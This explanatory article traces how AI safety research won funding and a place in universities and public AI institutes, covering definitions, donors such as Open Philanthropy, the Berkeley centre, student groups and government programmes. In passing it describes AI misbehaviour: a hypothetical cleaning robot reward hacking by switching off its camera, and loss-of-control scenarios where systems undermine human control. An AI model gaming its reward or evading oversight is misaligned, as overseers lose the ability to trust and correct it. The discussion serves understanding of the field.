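# AI safety research in academic AI institutes: how it gained funding and a place

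## What is AI safety research, and what is an academic AI institute?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Until about 2015, few university AI departments worked on it under that name. The early warnings about advanced AI came mostly from philosophers and independent writers, and much of the early technical work came from nonprofits and company laboratories. Since then, the subject has gained grants, professorships, research groups and doctoral programmes in universities and publicly funded AI institutes. The change appears larger or smaller depending a good deal on what one counts as safety research, and how it came about depends partly on who funds an institute and on what terms.

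### Narrow and broad definitions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the subject to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both argued that machines far more capable than people could end human life. The concern became a technical agenda in 2016, when Dario Amodei and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper describes five problems that an ordinary machine learning group could start on without taking a view on human extinction, and illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking things (a negative side effect). It might earn its reward for seeing no mess by switching off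 its own camera (reward hacking). Its owner cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits that were harmless in an office may be dangerous in a factory (robustness to distributional shift).

Narrowly defined, AI safety research tries to prevent loss of control over advanced AI and catastrophic misuse of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Catastrophic misuse would be, for instance, an attacker using a model to develop a biological weapon. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), one project under this definition, surveys published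 accounts of how people might lose control, to identify the properties an AI system would need for this to happen. These include capabilities, such as the ability to operate with great autonomy, and propensities, meaning tendencies to use those capabilities to undermine human control.

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It overlaps with control but differs from it. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a system perfectly aligned with its developer would remain controllable, but sufficient safeguards might also keep an unaligned system under control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society badly enough.

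The broad definition includes all of this, as well as robustness (behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances), reliability (doing the intended job consistently), privacy, fairness and security (resisting cyberattacks and leaks). A typical project is a benchmark that adds blur or noise to photographs and measures how many an image classifier then gets wrong. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) list a robustness benchmark of this kind among the influential contributions. The largest group of papers they reviewed dealt with noisy data and outliers, probably partly because they searched for variants of "robust" alongside "safe" and "align". However, they excluded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI.

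In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They find that many researchers would accept this in principle but in practice treat the field as mainly about catastrophes from future systems, which marginalises work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They think a good definition should explain what recognised safety projects have in common and also help to reduce harm. The second requirement matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects get funding and which experts policymakers consult.

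Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that this definition makes everything safety research by noting that it excludes a good deal, including work on whether an institution's use of power is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation. Their response is fair, but the category is still very wide. Under this definition, a department with a long-standing group on robust image recognition was doing safety research well before 2015, and could appear to expand its safety work just by relabelling existing research.

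Even a single publication can change its scope between editions. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Definitions also differ on misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, whereas Bengio and colleagues include harm from malicious misuse. Any count of safety papers or researchers should therefore be given with the definition used.

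### Capability research

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Examples include a training method that raises a model's scores in mathematics and software that halves the cost of running the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes technical safety research from capability research by its aim of making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

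One project can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Researchers use human ratings of language models' answers to train the models to follow instructions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh class this as a response to a lack of control over AI systems, but it also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Casper and Mindermann make a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Poor reliability and security hold back the adoption of agents, so improving them helps the industry grow and protects the public.

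### Four kinds of institution

An academic AI institute is a university lab or centre, or a publicly funded institute staffed largely by academics, whose main work is AI research.

A university lab may be one professor's research group, or several groups that share students, rooms and machines. The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which the computer scientist John McCarthy founded in 1963, includes many groups. A professor, called the principal investigator, leads each group and is responsible for its funding. Professors are usually appointed by a department, and are largely free to choose what they study as long as they can fund it.

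A university centre brings together people working on a subject, often from several departments, under its own director and budget. For example, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016 to work on safety. Professors in such centres normally keep their departmental posts, so a university can open a centre without creating any permanent jobs, and can close it as easily.

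A publicly funded national institute is a separate organisation with its own government funding. Canada's three national AI institutes are Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Such institutes overlap with the universities around them. The *International AI Safety Report* lists Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, under the Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, a nonprofit he also founded.

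A government AI safety institute is a state body, not an academic one, that tests AI systems or funds safety research. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and took its present name in February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the American and Japanese institutes of the time. It describes all three as technical government bodies that had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, mainly tested AI systems, and had no regulatory powers. Some analysts criticised these bodies for neglecting fairness and bias, in effect objecting that governments had chosen the narrow definition of AI safety.

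### How such places pay for research

Research statistics usually distinguish institutional funding from project funding. *Modes of Public Funding of R&D* (van Steen, 2012), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines institutional funding as money for an organisation that decides what to study, without the funder selecting projects. It defines project funding as money for a group or an individual to carry out an activity limited in scope, budget and time, normally based on a written proposal. The distinction is useful but too coarse for AI institutes, many of which also depend on donors and on companies that give them access to computers. The table lists the usual terms, though individual agreements vary a lot.

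| Type of funding | Who chooses the topic | How long it lasts | Whom it can employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core budget | The institute's leaders and its researchers | One year or several at a time, usually with renewal | Anyone, including permanent staff |
| Endowed post | The professor, within the field that the donor named | Indefinitely, from investment income | One professor, sometimes with a small team |
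| Chair (a personal award for a fixed term) | The holder, within a broad field | Often five years, sometimes renewable | Mainly students and postdoctoral researchers |
| Project grant | The researcher proposes and the funder approves | Commonly two to five years | Students and staff on fixed contracts |
| Targeted call | The funder sets the subject and researchers propose projects within it | Commonly one to five years | Students and staff on fixed contracts |
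| Gift | The recipient, unless the donor attaches conditions | Until the money runs out | Usually students and staff on fixed contracts |
| Donated computing | Usually the recipient, within the donor's terms of use | Often a year or less | Nobody |

Flexible funding is money whose recipient may change the research topic without the funder's approval. It includes core budgets, endowed posts, chairs and some gifts. Funding counts as flexible whether or not a group uses that freedom to move into safety research.

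Project grants give researchers more freedom than the table may suggest. The US federal rules in eCFR's *Revision of budget and program plans* require grant recipients to report departures from a project's approved scope or objectives, and to get permission in advance for some changes. According to George Washington University's *Change in Scope*, researchers need prior approval to change a project's aim, even if the budget stays the same, but not to change its method. Someone with a federal grant to make image classifiers more accurate could therefore switch algorithms without asking, but would need approval before switching to research on deception in language models.

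Chairs restrict the research topic less, but they are also temporary. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR runs a chairs programme that it says is meant to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, reports that each holder receives five years of dedicated funding for research and for training students. The funding also depends on the wider programme continuing. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the terms of one recent group of chairs would run to the end of a ten-year funding cycle in 2031, and that the federal government had not immediately agreed to a request to extend the programme to 2036.

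An endowed post avoids this problem but provides less money each year. The university invests the donation and spends only part of the return. If it spends 4 per cent of the fund each year, a gift of $5 million yields $200,000, which may cover one professor and not much else. As an ordinary gift, the same $5 million could pay for a sizeable group for several years, after which no money would be left.

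### What "institutional room" consists of

A subject can have money and still lack a secure place in an institute. Here, "institutional room" means the things that secure that place: permanent posts, doctoral places, computing, teaching, recognised publication venues and inclusion in the institute's strategy.

The idea has a basis in sociology. In 2005 Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a theory of "scientific/intellectual movements", collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. People in AI safety took an interest in the theory early. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as its head at the time, and summarised the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction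 of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can get jobs, funding, equipment and prestige, when it has places where members can meet potential recruits over a long period, and when it presents its ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

Frickel and Gross based these propositions on case studies and offered them as a starting point. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a commentary on the theory, objects that they generalise about favourable conditions without explaining in detail how particular institutions or sources of money produced a particular change. The objection also applies to AI safety, where the theory gives a reason to expect that funding helps but cannot show that a given grant changed a given department.

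A permanent post lets a professor keep supervising students after a grant runs out, and usually brings a say in whom the department hires next. Fixed-term funding rarely pays for such a post. Doctoral places supply new researchers. More than 250 graduate students finish their studies each year across Canada's three national AI institutes (CIFAR, 2026), a figure that covers every area of AI but gives some idea of the number of potential recruits. Teaching reaches students earlier, before they have chosen a supervisor. Access to computing limits the questions a group can study, because experiments on large models need expensive chips, and a group without them is limited to theory or smaller models.

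Publication venues matter because hiring committees in computer science give great weight to papers at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Much discussion of AI safety has taken place elsewhere. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as central platforms for some of the people involved, but left them out of their review. A doctoral student who published only on these forums would have struggled to get an academic job. Finally, a line about safety in the institute's strategy gives safety researchers something to cite when managers next allocate posts and money. It is also the easiest of the six to grant, since an institute can put safety in its plan without hiring anyone to work on it.

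## How did private money help AI safety enter university AI departments?

In the early 2010s, the people who worried most about advanced AI had little to do with university AI departments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had started in 2000 to bring about general AI sooner. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such a machine could do great harm. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was at Oxford, but in the Faculty of Philosophy. Only a minority of people at both places had a background in technical AI research, and the whole field depended on a small group of private donors.

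Computer scientists mostly avoided AI safety. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. So donors who wanted to fund AI safety research at universities first had to find professors willing to apply for the money.

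### The 2015 grants competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had recently co-founded in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included academics, the founders of DeepMind, and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute's announcement of the resulting grants, attributes the gift to the wide agreement Musk saw among researchers. If that is right, respected computer scientists endorsed the subject before there was any money in it for them.

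The institute invited proposals soon afterwards. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The first round was limited to $6 million of Musk's money, to be spent at exactly $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, so every shorter project left part of the later years' budget unassigned. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, with Dario Amodei as a technical adviser, and concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. They added $1,186,000, which also paid for short projects that did not fit Musk's schedule, and suggested that some teams spread their work over a longer period.

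Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams won a total of about $7 million. Many of the winners were established computer scientists. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president of the main AI society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, the society's president at the time, planned algorithms that would recognise an unfamiliar situation, act cautiously and ask a person for help. Stefano Ermon of Stanford wanted to develop methods of reasoning about uncertainty with guarantees about their worst errors.

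Other projects started from worries about much more capable machines. Owain Evans, at Oxford, worked on how AI systems could learn what people value by watching them choose. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose optimally, so they would infer that someone who puts off a dull task wants it done late. Evans proposed including procrastination and similar failings in the model of the person, so that the system could infer the person's values despite them. Paul Christiano proposed a system that does what its human operator would have done if consulted. This avoids interrupting the operator at every step, but the system goes wrong if it predicts badly.

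The rest went to a wide range of people, including Michael Webb at Stanford, who studied the economic effects of AI, Heather Roff, who studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Peter Asaro, who studied legal liability for machines that cause harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also won a grant. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre for policy and technical research led by Bostrom. The centre was based at the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). About a fifth of the money therefore went to existing specialists in existential risk, outside any AI department.

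Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that this competition would have funded the extra projects without its contribution, but fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. Several proposals, such as Ermon's, were also close to established computer science. They count as safety research under the broad definition, but the researchers did not have to change subject to win. Dietterich described his grant as starting a new line of work, but his quote comes from a press release and is weak evidence that he changed direction.

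The terms also put some departments off. The institute would pay no more than 15 per cent for overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, and some applicants did not know whether they could negotiate. It told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, though applying took a lot of paperwork and that sum would fund only a student or two. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this helped to explain why deep learning, which would soon become the most important part of AI, was somewhat under-represented.

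### A centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant, $5,555,550 over five years, for Stuart Russell to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks that concerned it.

The centre's other investigators and collaborators already had university posts. Those at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Two more computer scientists came from Cornell and two from Michigan. The grant could therefore fund safety research by faculty whom their departments had hired for other reasons.

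Open Philanthropy funded the centre mostly to build AI safety as a field. It expected the centre to help researchers learn about safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let those already interested spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. Its staff had been looking into how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that successful attempts very often included new academic centres.

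They had doubts about the centre and forecast only a 50 per cent chance that after two years it would meet a fairly modest standard: spending at least $2 million a year and having a reputation that at least one of their technical advisers considered reasonably good.

The money was for the centre as a whole, and the funder's account mentions no conditions on how to divide it between staff, students and equipment. The topics it says the centre "may" study include learning what people value from text and video by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goal that would explain observed behaviour. Others are how to represent vague goods such as health, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and how human inconsistency limits all of this work. Russell had introduced inverse reinforcement learning in the late 1990s, so the funder was backing a professor's existing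 ideas. On this evidence, the grant left the centre more freedom than an ordinary project grant would, but not enough to switch to unrelated research such as faster image recognition.

The case that money made a difference is stronger here than in 2015. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that was already committed or soon would be. He thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. He had a large application pending with the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder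 of computer science, but a decision was months away and competition was strong. Without the grant, Russell would presumably have kept studying safety with a handful of students, and the centre would probably have opened later or been smaller, if it opened at all.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the centre in 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the sum as $11,955,246 over five years for more research and student training, or about $2.4 million a year, a little over twice the annual rate of the first grant. After a decade, the centre still owed much of its existence to one donor, whose second grant was due to run out in about 2026.

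### Turning the worries into machine learning problems

A professor who wanted a student to work on safety still needed a problem the student could turn into a finished, publishable project. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described five such problems in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* connects three of them to earlier arguments: negative side effects to Bostrom's paperclip machine story, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

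In Bostrom's story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. The 2016 paper describes the same problem in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because its reward doesn't account for the vase. One remedy is to subtract reward for changing the surroundings. A student can test this in a small simulated room and will soon find that, if the penalty covers all change, the program may also try to stop people from moving things. The student then has to find a better measure of the change that the program itself caused, which is an ordinary research problem.

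Scalable oversight also became a problem that researchers could test. In 2016 nobody could run an experiment on supervising a superintelligence, but a researcher could take a standard video game, show the learning program its score in only a small fraction of rounds, and measure how far it fell behind a program that always saw the score. Any method that narrowed the gap would be worth submitting to a conference, whether or not its author believed that AI could cause human extinction.

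Campos and Schiff count "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the main things that brought AI safety into mainstream academia. Donors deserve only a little of the credit. Two coauthors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had won grants in the 2015 competition, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on that competition. But Amodei and several other coauthors worked at companies, so private money helped mostly through salaries at Google and OpenAI.

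### Fellowships and student groups

Donors also paid for students directly. A doctoral student usually depends on a supervisor's grants and so works on what those grants are for. A fellowship that covers the student's stipend and fees gives them more freedom to choose a topic. Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students in machine learning in 2018. The Future of Life Institute later started fellowships, named after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who want to work on existential risks from AI. A doctoral fellowship ends with the degree, however, and doesn't create a post in the department for the person it trained.

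Student groups reached people earlier and at much lower cost. Many grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI among the greatest risks to humanity. The groups usually ran a reading course with weekly discussions, using a curriculum that Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, first compiled in 2021. In spring 2022, groups ran the course at nine universities and institutes, including Oxford, Stanford, MIT and Mila. At Georgia Tech, 33 people took part. The organisers gave a free copy of Russell's book *Human Compatible* to anyone who filled in a short form, and donors offered money for books and snacks.

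After the course, about 15 of the 33 participants at Georgia Tech planned to work on AI safety. That is a striking share if the plans lasted, but the participants had signed up for a course on the subject and the organisers had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the course influenced their plans. The groups probably did find interested students whom nobody else was looking for, since about 30 of the 33 had no previous contact with the effective altruism group there.

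Not all of these recruits were headed for universities. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022, according to Transformer. OpenAI set up a fellowship in 2026 that pays outsiders to spend about five months on safety research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows can work at Constellation, a nonprofit centre in Berkeley, and need no particular academic credentials. Programmes like these are as much an alternative to university as a way into it for students deciding whether to begin a doctorate. Pay also draws students away from university. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

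### Donor money up to 2026

Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had granted about $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports more than $205 million in grants between January 2024 and late 2025. Both totals combine grants to universities, nonprofits and individuals, so they don't show how much AI departments received. Grants to universities did continue. Donors supported AI institutes in Montreal in 2017 and Tübingen in 2026, and Open Philanthropy helped fund a research programme run jointly with the National Science Foundation.

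The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, gave tens of millions of dollars to AI safety in 2022 but closed that November when his exchange, FTX, collapsed. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, was a steadier donor. In 2025 it put $10 million into AI safety research, much of it at universities, in grants of up to $500,000 each.

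In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026), which had funded cybersecurity work for a decade, announced $100 million over five years for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Universities, think tanks and other independent bodies may apply. An early grant of $3.4 million went to a University of Virginia team led by Stephen Turner to study how well AI systems' scores on biology benchmarks predict what people can do with them in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The study concerns catastrophic misuse, so it falls within the narrow definition of AI safety, although its funder had no particular roots in the early AI safety community.

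AI companies have become donors too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside alignment researchers, including academic laboratories. In February 2026, it gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. That gift and support from Microsoft and others brought the fund to more than £27 million, and 60 projects in eight countries won the first grants, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts typical awards at between £50,000 and £1 million. The larger awards would fund a small university group for several years.

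Future donations may depend on the same companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. If even a small fraction of that money reached universities, it would far exceed the funding described above. The budgets of researchers who look for faults in AI systems would also rise and fall with the share prices of the companies that sell those systems.

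### How well does the sociology fit?

The history of AI safety matches the four propositions in Frickel and Gross's *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) fairly well, but the match is less informative than it looks.

The theory expects movements to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with their field. It fails to explain where the ideas of AI safety came from, because they arose among people with no standing in computer science. It better explains how those ideas got into AI departments. Russell, Veloso and Dietterich were among the most eminent AI researchers, and the 2015 call for proposals, quoted in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), objected that the field had until then concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose".

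The second proposition, which concerns resources such as jobs, funding and prestige, bears most directly on donors. The Berkeley centre supports it. The 2015 competition fits less well, because prestige seems to have attracted money as well as money bringing prestige. Money also achieved more outside universities, which suggests that a movement can gain resources without becoming well established in university departments. According to Transformer, companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work of making AI models safe, because universities have less computing power and move more slowly.

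Places to meet potential recruits come third. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* lists what Frickel and Gross had in mind: laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. By 2022 AI safety had all of these, as well as student groups, and donors paid for many of them. But a group that meets at a university may be recruiting for a company or nonprofit, so its success does not necessarily add to a department's safety research.

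The last proposition, on framing, fits best. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented problems to machine learning researchers in terms they already used. Student organisers also circulated advice in 2022 to leave "existential risk" out of their publicity so as to look more mainstream. Framing cost very little compared with a research centre. The paper quite possibly did more than any single grant to bring computer scientists in, but nobody has measured either effect.

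The theory is hard to use as a test here because eminent supporters, money, meeting places and better framing all arrived within about two years, so their effects are hard to separate. Then ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made AI risk a subject of ordinary conversation. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and it might have become one without any philanthropy. In Muehlhauser's interview, Frickel conceded that single cases reveal little about the wider forces behind a movement, and wanted studies that compare many cases. For AI safety, a useful study would compare similar departments that did and did not get donor money before 2022.

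### Did the donors choose the questions?

If donors helped establish AI safety in universities, they may also have decided which version of it was established there. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people concerned with existential risk and others with overlapping interests have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety papers and prize competitions, and argue that community-building and research reinforce each other in all of these. For example, a student might join a reading group, adopt its moral concerns along with its technical ideas, then move to a technology company and read the community's research in the evenings. In their view, outsiders who want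 to judge the field's claims should understand the culture that produced them.

The editors of the special issue in which the paper appeared argued more broadly that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the passage.

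A fair amount of evidence supports the worry about concentration. Campos and Schiff think it hard to exaggerate how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered, and note that it let the funder express its strategic preferences through many channels. There were also personal ties. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped to create Open Philanthropy, disclosed in 2015 that two of its analysts shared a house with the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had submitted two proposals to the competition. Another analyst, who took part in decisions about the grant, was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and a friend of one of the people running the competition. GiveWell deserves credit for disclosing this, but a university ethics office would have wanted some of these people to recuse themselves. Later, some senior scholars of existential risk privately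 feared that criticising effective altruism would cost them grants from Open Philanthropy, though the critics who reported this did not know whether the fear was justified.

It is harder to show that the money changed which questions researchers asked. Russell's ideas came before the money, and Ermon's proposal would have fit in many computer science departments. In such cases, donors change a field by choosing which existing interests will grow. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a neural network, is a better example of money redirecting research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a less conspiratorial explanation, that students needed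 advisers and funders needed people to fund. Either way, some academics who worked on language processing took it up.

Donors' preference for technical work is better documented. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that large alignment funds, such as OpenAI's 2023 grants and the Alignment Project, mainly targeted technical research. It argues that funders should allow for the higher cost of studies with human participants, and that existing safety fellowships reproduce the field's narrow range of methods. The criticism has some merit, but the Alignment Project also funds economics and cognitive science, so the range of funded work is wider than the paper suggests.

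Funders and their defenders have several answers. Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that nobody could yet know which lines of research would prove useful, and that it had hoped to support people from a variety of backgrounds. The awards for work on weapons, liability and jobs show that it did so, at least in that round. OpenAI states that its contribution to the Alignment Project has no influence on how the fund selects projects, which is plausible because the UK AI Security Institute makes the choice. Applicants who would like OpenAI's money again may still be cautious.

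The early donors could also say that hardly anyone else was offering to pay. Transformer notes that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. When a single funder supports most of a neglected subject, it has influence partly because few others fund the work, and the remedy is more funders. Staff at Open Philanthropy have said that they would welcome other funders of similar size.

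*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe, including the community's reliance on trust and reputation, but proposes a different remedy. Under its proposed code, safety researchers would have to publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders could check and challenge the results. This would help with the quality of individual papers but do much less about the choice of subject, because outsiders who can reproduce the results of funded research still have no say in which research gets funded.

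## How did governments come to fund AI safety research at universities?

Governments were late to fund AI safety research at universities, and they did so mostly through targeted calls for proposals. The United States opened one in 2023, partly with a private donor's money, and another in 2026 through its defence research agency. Britain opened a large competition for alignment research in 2025. These funders disagreed considerably about what counts as safety, and their newer grants are too short to do much for a department's permanent staff.

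### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on learning-enabled systems, which are machines or software that use machine learning, such as self-driving cars. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF planned to spend $20 million in total.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, a quarter of the planned budget, for NSF to pass on to researchers. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. This arrangement put a public agency between the donor and the professors, which partly addresses the worry that one donor would choose the field's questions. The donors still had some say over the subject,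 since the programme's stated objective was to build on the joint goals of all three partners.

It is unclear whether the gift led NSF to create the programme or only made it bigger. Three of NSF's computing divisions managed the call, so there was some interest inside the agency, and engineers had long worked on proving that the software in aircraft and cars behaves correctly.

Applicants had to define precisely what they meant by "safe". Each proposal had to describe the learned parts of the system, state in plain English a safety property for the whole system, and list the assumptions about its surroundings under which that property would hold. It also had to propose a technique for establishing how far the system had that property, and a plan for validating the technique. A team working on a delivery robot, for instance, might aim to show that the robot stays at least a metre from pedestrians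 99.99 per cent of the time, on dry pavements in daylight. It would need a way to estimate that percentage that accounted for rare cases, such as a child running out from behind a van, and simulations or trials to show that the estimate was sound. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a required section. Teams asking for more than $800,000 had to experiment on a real system.

The call also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by improving performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. This sensible rule guards against capability research relabelled as safety better than most definitions of AI safety do. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which looks odd given what the US government chose to fund three years later.

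Most of the call fits the broad definition of AI safety, but parts come close to the narrow one. Its list of behaviours that researchers might try to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is more or less the alignment problem. It also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models to find faults that outside testing would miss.

NSF later announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million, all led by universities. Most concern machines that move or control something. A University of Virginia team proposed to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improve the software to prevent those failures. Princeton researchers planned a monitor that continuously watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to work on power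 grids during unusual events. Only two of the 11 project summaries are clearly about systems that generate text or other sequences. One describes a Harvard project on mathematically grounded checks for programs like ChatGPT, and the other describes a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois on verifying and enforcing constraints on what such systems produce.

A donor worried about losing control of advanced AI therefore helped to pay for a good deal of research on robots and vehicles. That is defensible, since a method for guaranteeing a robot's behaviour might carry over to more general systems. But the programme is weak evidence that professors changed subject, because safe reinforcement learning and autonomous vehicle testing were already established topics, and many of the winners could probably have applied without moving far from their earlier work.

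The $10.9 million is close to one year's planned spending, so the announcement may not cover the whole programme. NSF has since archived the call, which leaves American academics without this source of money for new projects. Archiving does not suggest that the programme was cancelled, because agencies routinely archive calls after the last deadline, and this one offered awards from only two years' budgets.

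### AI Forge

The White House began the next American initiative in July 2025. In *America's AI Action Plan*, it called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on three subjects with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI. DARPA announced the resulting programme in *AI Forge* on 1 June 2026.

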